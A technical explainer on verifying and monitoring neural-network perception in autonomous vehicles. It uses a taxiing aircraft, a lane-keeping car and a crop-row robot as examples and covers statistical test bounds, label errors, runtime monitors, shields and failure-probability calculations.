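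The same rules could be used to train a network by penalising only unsafe estimates, instead of every departure from the true state as ordinary training does. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this could produce a better network but have not tried it. Their industrial partner uses the rules to work out requirements for the network.

### Equal accuracy, unequal safety

Păsăreanu and colleagues published how often TaxiNet confuses the classes, based on the 11,108 images from their partner. When the aircraft is on the right, for instance, the network outputs "right" with probability 0.602 and "middle" with probability 0.398. When the aircraft points right, the network outputs "right" with probability 0.516, "straight" with 0.377 and "left" with 0.107. They treat the errors in distance and heading as independent, so the probability of a complete estimate is the probability of its distance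 class multiplied by that of its heading class.

The percentages below do not appear in the paper. They are a calculation from its probabilities and from the safe estimates in the automaton.

| True class | Exactly right | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| [1][0] middle, straight | 65% | 100% |
| [1][1] middle, pointing left | 92% | 99.8% |
| [0][0] left, straight | 22% | 99% |
| [0][1] left, pointing left | 31% | 97% |
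| [1][2] middle, pointing right | 50% | 90% |
| [2][0] right, straight | 41% | 88% |
| [2][2] right, pointing right | 31% | 74% |

At [2][2] the three safe estimates have probabilities of 0.398 × 0.516, 0.602 × 0.377 and 0.602 × 0.516, which add up to 0.743. At [0][1], the mirror image, the network is exactly right just as often, but 97 per cent of its estimates are safe. There it places the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway about two times in three, which is safe as long as it also gives the heading as left, and it does so 96 per cent of the time. It identifies a right-pointing heading correctly only 52 per cent of the time, so at [2][2] it often gets both position and heading wrong. The most common dangerous estimate, [1][0], accounts for 15 per cent of estimates there.

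Accuracy alone is a poor guide to where to spend the effort. The network is exactly right in only 22 per cent of cases at [0][0], yet that class is one of the safest. An average over all classes is no better. With equally many images from each class, the network would give safe estimates 92 per cent of the time overall, but only 74 per cent of the time at [2][2].

### LaneNet and a robot between crop rows

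For the lane-keeping car, Hsieh and colleagues had computed a safe radius for each cell of the state space. They tested the assumption by measuring the share of images in each cell for which LaneNet's estimate lies within that radius of the fitted centre. They collected at least 300 simulated images per cell, spread evenly over the states in the cell, over roads with two, four and six lanes, and over daylight and dawn.

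The scores depend on how much tolerance each invariant leaves. When the invariant requires that the tracking error not grow, cells near the centre of the lane score close to zero, and the outer corners of the grid also score badly. Only the corners score badly when the invariant is the barrier. In the corners, the network itself is the problem, or at least the car has little room for the network's mistakes.

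Smaller cells raise the scores because they allow larger radii and let the straight-line fit follow the network's bias more closely. In the finest grid, which has 160 cells, several cells score above 90 per cent. The scores also rise when the test contains only two-lane roads, because LaneNet's outputs then vary less and more of them fit within the same radius. A manufacturer could therefore approve the system for two-lane roads first.

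The second test used CropFollow, the system that steers the crop-row robot. The robot must stay within 38 centimetres of the middle to avoid hitting the crop, and within 30 degrees of the row's direction because the network becomes very inaccurate beyond that. The simulated fields contained maize at three growth stages and tobacco at two. Hsieh and colleagues divided the states into 25, 100 and 400 cells and found nearly the same pattern as for the car. Scores rose with finer cells but stayed low in the outer corners and in the band where the invariant leaves no tolerance. This makes the pattern less likely to be specific to LaneNet.

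Hsieh and colleagues also ran the car with LaneNet replaced by random picks from the permitted sets of the coarsest grid. Over 50 runs of three seconds, the average tracking error was close to that of the real system. This is evidence that the sets describe LaneNet's typical behaviour, but averages over short runs are weak evidence about rare errors.

### How many images are enough

A score from 300 images is only an estimate of the network's true rate of safe answers. Hsieh and colleagues limit the difference with Hoeffding's inequality. If a share p̂ of N independent images passes, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

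p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For N = 300 images in a cell and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.062. So if 95 per cent of the images pass, one can be 90 per cent confident that the true share is at least 88.8 per cent. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 11,500 images per cell.

The 90 per cent confidence also applies to each cell separately, so across 160 cells as many as 16 bounds could be wrong on average. For all 160 to hold together with 90 per cent confidence, each needs δ = 0.1/160, which widens the margin from 0.062 to 0.111. Finer grids improve the fit, but they widen this margin further and need more images. At 300 images per cell, 160 cells need 48,000 images, and the crop robot's 400 cells need 120,000.

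When no image fails, a much tighter bound is available. If the true failure rate is p, all n independent images pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 300 passes and no failures, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of only 7 per cent for the same data, because it ignores that pass/fail results vary less when the failure rate is near zero. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals in each cell, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. With no failures, the one-sided version gives the same 3/n rule.

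Under this rule, the failure rate could still be 0.027 per cent even if all 11,108 TaxiNet images had passed. For a camera taking ten images a second, that is one dangerous estimate about every six minutes. All these bounds also require the images to be independent. Thirty seconds of video at ten frames a second contains 300 images, but most show nearly the same scene, so they count as far fewer independent images.

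### What a pass leaves open

The bounds apply to new images drawn in the same way as the test images. Hsieh and colleagues drew their test images evenly from simulated states and surroundings, and they warn against reading the score as the probability that the system is safe. A real car does not visit all states equally often, and its perception errors affect which states it visits.

A test of TaxiNet can mislead if its images are collected while a perfect controller keeps the aircraft on the centre line. Nearly all of them belong to [1][0], where every estimate is safe, so the network passes. In operation, however, TaxiNet often mistakes a straight heading for a left one. By the published probabilities, the controller turns right in 29 per cent of the steps that start at [1][0], which takes the aircraft to [2][2]. The network does worst in that class, and the test set has hardly any images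 of it.

Miao and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in their driving simulations. They trained a second network to map an estimate to a set of true states that could have produced it, using 5,000 pairs gathered by running a safe controller for three hours in 20 kinds of weather and on three types of road. On scenarios outside the training data, the predicted set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases. They then used the sets to correct the car's perception in 45 scenarios that had ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction prevented this in 33 scenarios. In the logs of the other 12, or 27 per cent, they found true states outside the predicted sets. Conformance per image was high, but a few misses at a critical moment are enough to cause a failure. The training data may have contributed, because a safe controller seldom brings a car close to danger.

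A pass may no longer hold when the surroundings change. In one test image by Peper and colleagues, adding noise raised the error in a car's estimated position from 0.01 to 0.58 on a track 1.8 units long. To measure such shifts, they record how often each estimate occurs in each cell and put an interval around every frequency. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and compute, for each cell, the probability that the new frequencies lie inside the old intervals.

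Peper and colleagues tried this with a simulated agent that has to come within 2 units of a goal whose position it can only estimate. In four datasets from the original environment, the median probability over all cells was between 0.65 and 0.78, and the agent always succeeded. In ten environments that added a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units, the median was zero, and the agent's success rate fell from 51 per cent at the smallest shift to 3 per cent at the largest. These shifts are large for a 2-unit target. They left out smaller ones because they could not tell whether the original guarantee still covered them. The worst cells matter most for safety, but the median does not show how bad they are. They used it because the minimum mostly reflects cells with too little data.

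### Errors in the labels

A test can be no more accurate than its labels. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the three-dimensional boxes annotators use to mark vehicles can be up to 2.5 metres out of place, with fast objects the worst affected. A laser scanner sweeps across a scene instead of capturing it all at once, and annotations that ignore this are systematically wrong for moving objects. The effect on benchmark results was larger than the usual improvement from one leading method to the next.

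Labels can also be missing. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares original labels with checked ones and finds missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes. In KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, most of the errors concern small objects. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) sorts the annotation errors in automotive projects into 18 types and describes them as systemic, not random. If the errors are systemic, collecting more images does not help, because the statistical bounds above account only for random sampling error.

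For a local specification, a small label error matters most at the boundary between two classes. Suppose an aircraft is 2.8 metres right of the line and points right, but is labelled as 2.6 metres right. The test then applies the rule for [1][2] instead of the rule for [2][2], so it accepts the estimate [1][0], even though that estimate would send the aircraft off the taxiway in the model.

If engineers know how large the label errors can be, they can accept only estimates that are safe for every true state within that error of the label. For the cart on the four-metre track, the safe estimates run from 2x − 3.6 to 2x + 3.6. With labels accurate to 10 centimetres, the test should accept only those from 2x − 3.4 to 2x + 3.4. Simulators avoid label errors because they provide the exact state, and both the LaneNet and the TaxiNet tests relied on them. However, the network may not do equally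 well on real images.

### Acting on a failure

An image can fail the LaneNet test even when the network's estimate is harmless, because the balls leave out many such estimates. An engineer can check for this by running the failed estimate through the controller and the plant model for every state in question. If every next state is still inside the invariant, the ball was too small, and smaller cells or a better shape may solve the problem. If a next state is outside the invariant, the estimate is unsafe in the state that led to it.

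The pattern of failures then shows what to improve. At [2][2], TaxiNet confuses both distances and headings, and it isn't obvious which to work on. The published probabilities settle it. Perfect distance estimates would raise the share of safe answers from 74 to 89 per cent. If the network instead recognised right-pointing aircraft as reliably as left-pointing ones, with no change in its distance estimates, the share would rise to 98 per cent. More training images of aircraft that point right are therefore the better investment. (This too is a calculation from the paper's figures, and it assumes that better headings leave the distance errors unchanged.)

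Changing the controller can also help. Miao and colleagues tested three steering methods with the same perception networks, roads and weather. Of the 12 scenarios that their correction failed to fix, nine used pure pursuit, three used the Stanley controller, and none used the third method, a simple geometric rule. The LaneNet study also used the Stanley controller, so a poor score there may not be due to LaneNet alone. Hsieh and colleagues see their maps as a guide for designing the network and the controller, and for deciding the conditions under which the system may operate.

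### Weighing errors by their consequences

Researchers working on self-driving cars have reached a related idea from a different starting point. Standard scores such as precision and recall measure how many detected objects are real and how many real objects a system detects. They weight every error equally, so missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead.

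*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes several attempts to measure how much perception errors matter for driving. The simplest weights errors by where they occur in the field of view. Another, called PKL, runs a planner on the detected objects and then on the true ones, and measures how much the probabilities it assigns to the car's possible paths change. A third uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, to define a "safety-critical miss" as a situation that is dangerous in reality but not in the perceived scene, and a "safety-critical ghost" as one that is dangerous in the perceived scene but not in reality.

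A later proposal by Salay and colleagues, also in the review, comes closest to a perception assumption. Perception passes if every action the driving rules allow in the perceived scene is also allowed in the true scene. This condition constrains the estimate relative to the ground truth and applies to any planner that follows the rules. It is therefore stricter than the weakest assumption for one particular planner, which might never choose a dangerous action that is allowed only in the perceived scene.

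Other methods combine several factors into a score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision could do. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together because errors in one task can change how much errors in the other matter, as with TaxiNet's distance and heading errors at [2][2].

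Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express each error as the effort needed to avoid a collision. Suppose the car approaches a phantom object at distance R with closing speed Δv and needs a time t to react. To avoid "hitting" the phantom, it has to brake at

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)).

A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.3 metres per second squared to stop before reaching a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead. False Speed Reduction multiplies the average braking by how long the phantom persists. For real objects that the system misses, Maximum Deceleration Rate is the hardest braking required at any moment. A third metric, Lateral Evasion Acceleration, measures how sharply the car would have to steer instead of braking.

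Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three detection systems on two public driving datasets. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The metrics also changed how the systems compared. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, about 36,000 against 40,000, but its phantoms lasted longer and would have reduced speed by a total of about 60,000 metres per second, against 40,000 for CenterPoint's. On the other dataset, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint's phantoms would have caused the greater loss of speed.

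These metrics need no model of a particular controller, so researchers can use them early in development and compare systems from different makers. However, no theorem shows that a system that scores well is safe. An error below the threshold may still be dangerous for a car that brakes late, and many errors above it are harmless. The filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path. The result also depends on how the test matches detections to labels, since a car detected 2.1 metres from its labelled position counts as missed. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find failures worth examining, but advise against using them to certify a system as safe.

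## Monitoring the assumption while the system runs

Unlike test images, camera frames taken on the taxiway have no label giving the aircraft's true state. The assumption for TaxiNet permits the estimate [1][0] when the aircraft is in class [2][0] but forbids it in class [2][2], so a runtime monitor that receives only the estimate can't determine which rule applies. To address this, engineers can derive an assumption that uses only estimates, measure the true state with other sensors, or work out which true states are possible given an estimate.

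### Watching the estimates alone

The seven-state assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed over estimates alone can serve as a monitor, because its states track the aircraft's true class. The monitor starts in the state for [1][0]. It stays there if the estimate makes the controller go straight, and moves to the state for [2][2] if the estimate makes the controller turn right. From that state, any estimate that does not make the controller turn left sends the monitor to an abort state, which it cannot leave.

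For example, the sequence [1][0], [1][1], [2][0] passes. The sequence [1][0], [1][1], [1][0] ends in an abort at the third estimate, because the controller has already responded to the second by turning the aircraft towards the right-hand edge. The monitor checks each estimate before the controller acts on it, so the aircraft is still on the taxiway when the monitor raises the alarm. This method is a form of dead reckoning, which works out a position from the starting point and the steering since.

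Hiding the true class can make an assumption stricter, as hiding the speed did for the fast and slow cars. Suppose two runs contain the same estimates but different true classes, and only one ends off the taxiway. An assumption that mentions true classes can forbid only the unsafe run, but an assumption over estimates alone can't distinguish the two, so it has to forbid both to guarantee safety. No such pair of runs exists in the TaxiNet model, which has no disturbance, so hiding the true class doesn't make the seven-state monitor any stricter.

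### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the monitor with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. They rebuilt the controller and the aircraft in PRISM and represented the camera and network by the error frequencies measured on the 11,108 images. They used PRISM to confirm that the monitored model never breaks either safety limit.

They then computed the probability that the monitor aborts within a given number of steps, for two versions of the network. This probability tends to 1 for both as the run gets longer, though much more slowly for the more accurate version. This has to happen in such a model because from every state some sequence of errors with a positive probability leads to an abort, and on a long enough run one of those sequences will occur.

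The paper prints one set of error frequencies, from which one can calculate the speed:

| Estimates since the start | Probability of an abort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 20 | 75% |

(These percentages are not in the paper. They treat errors on successive images as independent, as the PRISM model does.)

The monitor stops half of all runs within ten images, but a more lenient one would be unsafe. Because the assumption is the weakest that keeps the controller safe, every run the monitor stops would otherwise have broken a limit in the model. Stops are therefore as frequent as failures would be without the monitor, and only a better network or a different controller would make them rarer.

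### What drift does to the monitor

The monitor doesn't need access to the true state because the starting point is known and the modelled motion is deterministic. Under these conditions, its state always gives the aircraft's true class, so the controller could steer by the monitor and ignore the camera.

Uncertain motion changes this. In the five-position lane with drift, the estimates-only assumption is empty, and a short calculation shows when the safe reports run out. Let the car start at 0, and let S be the sum of the signs of the first t reports, which is how far the controller has steered the car to the left. The drifts so far can add up to anything from −t to t, so the car may be anywhere from −t − S to t − S. It is certain to be on the road only if

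t − 2 ≤ S ≤ 2 − t.

After one step, S can be −1, 0 or 1. After two steps it has to be 0. After three it would have to be at least 1 and at most −1, so no sequence of three reports is safe against every drift.

A network that always reports the exact position satisfies the full assumption, but the estimates-only monitor would stop it by the third report. This monitor uses estimates only to predict the next command, not as evidence of where the car is.

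If engineers leave the drift out of the model, the monitor still runs but can miss danger. Suppose a gust pushes the aircraft from [1][0] to [2][0] while the controller steers straight. The monitor stays in its state for [1][0], where it accepts every estimate, including one that makes the controller turn the aircraft right and off the taxiway.

### Ground truth from other sensors

The lane monitor would recover if it received the true position at every second step. From each of the five positions, some pair of reports keeps the car on the road whatever the next two drifts are. At position 2, for instance, both reports must be positive. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that other sensors could sometimes supply the true state.

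Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a system of this kind for a taxiing aircraft, built at the aerospace company Collins Aerospace. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centre line without the network:

- The preferred monitor adds up GPS velocities.
- If GPS is missing or less accurate, a second monitor finds the centre line with conventional edge and pattern detection.
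- If both are unavailable, a third monitor adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, starting from the last good position.

To provoke failures, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

These monitors check the aircraft's position, but the same sensors could also check each estimate against the full assumption. An uncertain reading narrows the set of acceptable estimates, just as an uncertain label does. On the four-metre cart track, the independent reading must be accurate to within 0.8 metres to guarantee that a perfect camera never causes a false alarm. But a cart that steered by the independent sensor alone would be safe with errors of up to 1.6 metres.

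So on this track, a sensor good enough to check the camera is more than good enough to replace it for safety. The camera is worth using only if it makes steering more accurate or smoother. Cofer divides the work the same way, with the network responsible for performance and the monitors for safety.

Test sites avoid this problem because they can have expensive position sensors that ordinary vehicles lack. Astorga and colleagues recommend checking there whether the perception contract held, as well as whether the vehicle stayed safe. Suppose the lane car is at position 1 and the network outputs −1. The controller steers right, and the car leaves the road only if it also drifts right. If all three drifts are equally likely, a test that checks only whether the car stayed on the road will miss this mistake two times out of three, while checking the assumption will detect it every time. Checking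 their contract also detects mistakes that are harmless only at low speed, such as LaneNet's misreading of the three-lane road.

Astorga and colleagues tested this on 800 simulated 20-second drives, each with at least 400 estimates. Each check took 0.003 seconds on average. With the relaxed invariant and the more detailed form of contract, the verdict was right for 99.9 per cent of estimates in regions where all the training estimates had been safe, and for 88.6 per cent in the other regions where they had found a contract. An estimate that satisfies the contract provably preserves the invariant, so the wrong verdicts must be false alarms, apart from any caused by numerical error. A false alarm would stop a car on a public road, though on a test site it just wastes an engineer's time.

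### Working back from an estimate

An estimate usually gives some evidence of the true state, and a monitor can use that evidence if engineers know what errors the network makes. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a second neural network to turn an estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true value. It also penalised large ellipsoids, because one that covered the whole room would always contain the true value.

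They used it to land a small quadcopter on a pad located by camera. A motion-capture system tracked the quadcopter, and most of the error arose because the camera and the motion capture were not synchronised. On test data, the ellipsoid did not contain the pad's true position in less than 0.2 per cent of cases. To land, the quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. It landed safely with a controller that accounted for the ellipsoid but failed with a baseline that ignored it.

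Miao and colleagues apply the idea to cruise control and lane keeping, and correct the estimate instead of stopping the car. At each step their method does the following:

1. Find the states that could have produced the estimate, and discard those outside the invariant R.
2. Choose the riskiest of the remaining states, based on the distance to the car in front, the distance to the lane edge and the heading.
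3. Give the controller the observation that a perfect sensor would report in that state.

They prove that the corrected car stays in R if the set from step 1 contains the true state, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

The last condition holds for following distance, because braking that is hard enough for the nearest possible car is also hard enough for one further away. It can fail when there is danger on both sides. If the cart may be at either end of its track, both ends are equally risky, but the command that brings it back from the right end would push it off the left.

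The map used in step 1 also can't be the weakest assumption. Tracing an estimate back through the weakest assumption gives exactly the states in which that estimate is safe, so the check would approve every estimate that is safe in at least one state. The map has to describe what the network actually does. Miao and colleagues define their map as a perception contract, which must be both correct and conformant. A network that conformed to a correct contract would need no correction, but their proof uses only conformance. In practice, they fit the map to data with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, and collect its outputs over repeated runs.

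With exact state information, the car was safe in all 54 tested combinations of road, weather and controller. With the real perception networks, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and rescued 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios. The rescued runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with exact state information, and none took more than 5.2 per cent longer, so the correction made the car safer without slowing it much.

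A single estimate also discards the information in earlier images. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) describes monitors that compress a sliding window of observations and use the result to bound how well the unseen true states satisfy a requirement. The bound is meant to hold with a chosen probability, and engineers calibrate it on recorded runs where the true states are available.

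### A fallback that is safe from the current state

In her 2023 talk, Pasareanu proposed that the system enter a "safe fail state" when the network violates the assumption. The PRISM model ends the run at that point, so it leaves out the distance an aircraft needs to stop. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second, pointing 30 degrees to the right of the centreline, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It rolls another 6.25 metres and moves 3.1 metres to the right before stopping. If it is more than 4.9 metres right of the centreline when the monitor detects the violation, it stops off the taxiway.

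At half that speed, the aircraft moves only 0.8 metres sideways before it stops. Cofer's system therefore has a command between "normal" and "halt". The system predicts where the aircraft would stop and can order it to slow down before ordering a halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance, gives the network time to recover, and avoids needless halts on a runway.

The fallback changes the assumption. Suppose that after an alarm the lane car stops steering, drifts once more and then stands still. This is safe from −1, 0 and 1 but not from the outer positions, where the last drift could take the car off the road. The monitor must therefore accept an estimate only if the car is certain to stay between −1 and 1. At position 1 the network must now report at least 1 instead of at least 0, and at position 0 it must report exactly 0 instead of any number. If the assumption is derived without the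 fallback, the monitor raises the alarm at the last moment when a correct estimate would still have kept the car on the road, and by then it may be too late to stop safely.

Handing control to a person also takes time, and the person must be able to respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit, but the pilot was unconscious and couldn't take over.

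Pasareanu describes guards that inspect the network's internal activations and reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Of the 11,108 TaxiNet images, 82 per cent passed. When an image is rejected, taking another is sometimes enough, so the system aborts, for example by handing over to the pilot, only after a set number of rejections. The aircraft keeps rolling while it takes more pictures, so each one leaves it less room to stop.

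### Shielding: filtering commands instead of estimates

A shield checks the controller's commands and blocks those that could lead to an unsafe state. Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that monitoring the network's outputs catches errors earlier. For TaxiNet the gain is slight, because each estimate triggers one fixed command, so rejecting [1][0] has the same effect as blocking "go straight". A more useful difference is that a rule about estimates can also be used to test and train the network. However, a shield can substitute a safe command, and it works even if the controller is itself a neural network whose responses are hard to predict.

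A shield, like a monitor, needs the true state. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network output a set of possible states. They use conformal prediction to calibrate the set so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows a command only if it is safe for every state in the set, which can leave the vehicle with no permitted command.

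Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the taxiing aircraft. When they required higher coverage, the sets grew, and the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95 per cent coverage it completed more runs than with a shield that relied on a single estimate, but at higher coverage it could complete fewer. The researchers list options for a stuck vehicle, including taking another reading, halting, going straight or calling an operator, but do not choose among them. They also note that the shield changes which states the robot visits, so the coverage measured beforehand may not hold in operation.

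Other shields combine the whole history of estimates. The simplest kind keeps a list of all the states the vehicle could be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the number of such lists can grow exponentially with the number of ambiguous observations. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found a more basic problem when they tried an earlier shield of this kind on TaxiNet. It could not guarantee safety from any list, so it blocked almost every run at the first step. As in the lane with drift, the possible states soon require conflicting commands. Unlike the estimates-only monitor, the shield uses estimates to rule states out, but it treats a state with a probability of one in ten thousand the same as one with a probability of a half.

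Their own shield therefore keeps track of probabilities, with a margin for the limited data behind them. In their example there are two states, and the probability of being in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the probability of state 1 becomes

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

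and in the best case about 0.87. If a command is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields on TaxiNet over runs of 20 steps, each with the threshold that gave the fewest failures:

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| History, with fixed error probabilities | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
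| History, with ranges of error probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The ranges help, but a quarter of the runs still fail because the network is often wrong and the shield allows some risk at every step. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. If the threshold is 0.95 and the aircraft's motion always keeps it safe after a permitted command, the guaranteed probability of safety over 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. The guarantee also holds only if the true error probabilities lie within the estimated ranges.

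## From forbidden errors to tolerable error rates

According to the published error frequencies, TaxiNet gives an unsafe estimate for about a quarter of the images in class [2][2]. These errors violate the weakest assumption, so the verdict is "unsafe", but it would be the same for a network that made one dangerous error in a million images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* points out that a contract can't quantify how safe the system is once the network violates it. Engineers deciding whether a network is good enough therefore need to know which error probabilities keep the risk of failure below a target, such as 1 per cent per run.

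### A bound from a single rate

Suppose that at every step the network violates the assumption with a probability of at most p, whatever happened before. It then gets through the first step without a violation with a probability of at least 1 − p. Given that it did, the same holds for the second step, and so on. A run without violations is safe, so

P(failure within T steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^T.

For 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds at ten images a second, the bound gives:

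| p | Largest possible risk | Failure-free samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 300,000 |

The last column applies the zero-failure rule at 95 per cent confidence. For a full hour of driving at the same 1 per cent target, the number rises to about 11 million.

The condition "whatever happened before" is hard to satisfy because errors come in clusters. Suppose one run in a hundred takes place in fog, where the network violates the assumption in a tenth of the steps, and that it never violates it in clear weather. The average rate is 0.001, but after one violation the car must be in fog, so the rate is 0.1. The bound of 63 per cent, calculated from the average, is too high for all runs taken together, since only about 1 per cent of them contain a violation, and too low for a run in fog, which is almost certain to contain one.

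A slightly weaker bound holds even when errors cluster. The chance that at least one of T events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the risk averaged over all runs is at most T·p, where p is the average error rate at each step. For p = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, this is again 1 per cent. But p must be the rate in the states and surroundings that the vehicle actually meets, so 300,000 frames from one sunny day are poor evidence of the error rate in fog.

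Even when its premise holds, the bound can be far too high, because a violation makes failure possible but not certain. In the five-position lane with three equally likely drifts, suppose the network reports the wrong side with probability 0.001 whenever the car is off centre. Ignoring these rare errors, the car spends a third of its time at position 0, where no report is dangerous, and the rest at 1 or −1. A wrong report at 1 or −1 takes the car off the road only if the drift pushes the same way, which happens one time in three. With the other two drifts, the car stays on the road and the next correct report brings it back. The risk per step is therefore about 2/3 × 1/3 × 0.001, which comes to 20 per cent over 1,000 steps, compared with the bound of 63 per cent.

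### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

To give credit for such recoveries, the calculation has to follow the vehicle from state to state. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the network reports each true state as each estimated state. They turn it into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one:

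1. Take a state of the vehicle and a label that the network might report.
2. Look up the state to which the controller would take the vehicle after that label.
3. Add the label's probability, taken from the matrix, to the probability of that transition.
4. Repeat for every label and every state.

A probabilistic model checker then computes how likely the chain is to satisfy the safety requirement.

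In the paper's example, a car must stop in cell 56 of a road if a pedestrian is on the pavement beside cell 57, and must not stop there otherwise. The network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 can lose one unit of speed per step and has just enough road to stop. It slows down if the label is "pedestrian" or "object", but not if it is "empty". To stop for a pedestrian, it therefore needs either of the first two labels nine times in a row and then "pedestrian". The probability that it stops correctly is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9 per cent. For a car with a top speed of 1, the probability is 67 per cent, because it can stop in a single step and only the last label matters.

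For a 99 per cent chance of stopping, the slow car needs a network that recognises 99 per cent of pedestrians. The fast car needs one that recognises about 99.8 per cent, if the misses divide equally between the other two labels. Badithela and colleagues also found that tuning the network to miss fewer pedestrians makes the car stop more often when nobody is there, so no setting is best for both rules.

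Păsăreanu and colleagues did the same for TaxiNet, with five classes of distance from the centre line and three of heading. The matrix replaces both the camera and the network, so its size depends on the number of classes, not the network's millions of parameters. When the aircraft is centred and straight, for instance, the network places it in the middle with probability 0.842, to the left with 0.010 and to the right with 0.148. It reads the heading as straight with probability 0.675, left with 0.304 and right with 0.021. The controller turns right if the estimate is "middle, pointing left", or "left" with any heading except right. The probability of a right turn is therefore 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979, or about 27 per cent.

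Running the published model with all the published probabilities gives a failure probability of about 18 per cent within ten estimates and 34 per cent within twenty. (These totals, and those for rarer errors below, are calculated from the paper's figures.) With three distance classes instead of five, the monitor's violation probability, which equals the failure probability in that model, was 49 per cent within ten estimates and 75 per cent within twenty. The network and images are the same, but a single wrong turn from the middle puts the aircraft in an outer class in the coarser model, while it takes two in the finer one. The absolute figures therefore depend as much on the grid as on the aircraft, so comparisons within one grid are safer.

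As before, the chain treats distance and heading errors, and errors in successive images, as independent. This can make it underestimate how often the system aborts. In the version with a runtime guard, the guard rejects 17.9 per cent of images, and the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of about three in a hundred million, but glare on the taxiway could plausibly cause ten in one second.

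### Running the calculation backwards

The analysis so far computes the risk from a given matrix. To derive a requirement, engineers vary the matrix's entries and find where the risk crosses the target.

If every kind of TaxiNet error became ten times rarer, the risk of failure over twenty estimates would fall more than a hundredfold, from 34 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. An aircraft that starts centred fails only after at least two errors, one that takes it off the centre line and another before it gets back, so when error rates are small, the risk is roughly proportional to their square. Meeting a 1 per cent risk target would require all the error rates to fall by the same factor, between five and six.

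The single-rate bound would require much greater accuracy because it has to use the rate in the worst class, where the aircraft is left of the line and pointing right. In that class, about a quarter of the estimates make the controller turn further right and break the heading limit. The bound needs this rate to be 0.0005 for twenty steps, so errors would have to be roughly a thousand times rarer. The chain allows more errors because the aircraft is hardly ever in that class.

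It also shows which errors matter. With errors ten times rarer, nearly nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from one sequence. The network first wrongly places a centred aircraft to the right, or reads its heading as right, and the controller turns left. The aircraft then comes back towards the line pointing right, and the network reads this heading as left. This all assumes that successive errors are independent. If one skid mark spoils several images in a row, the second error is no longer a rare coincidence, and the risk no longer falls with the square of the error rate.

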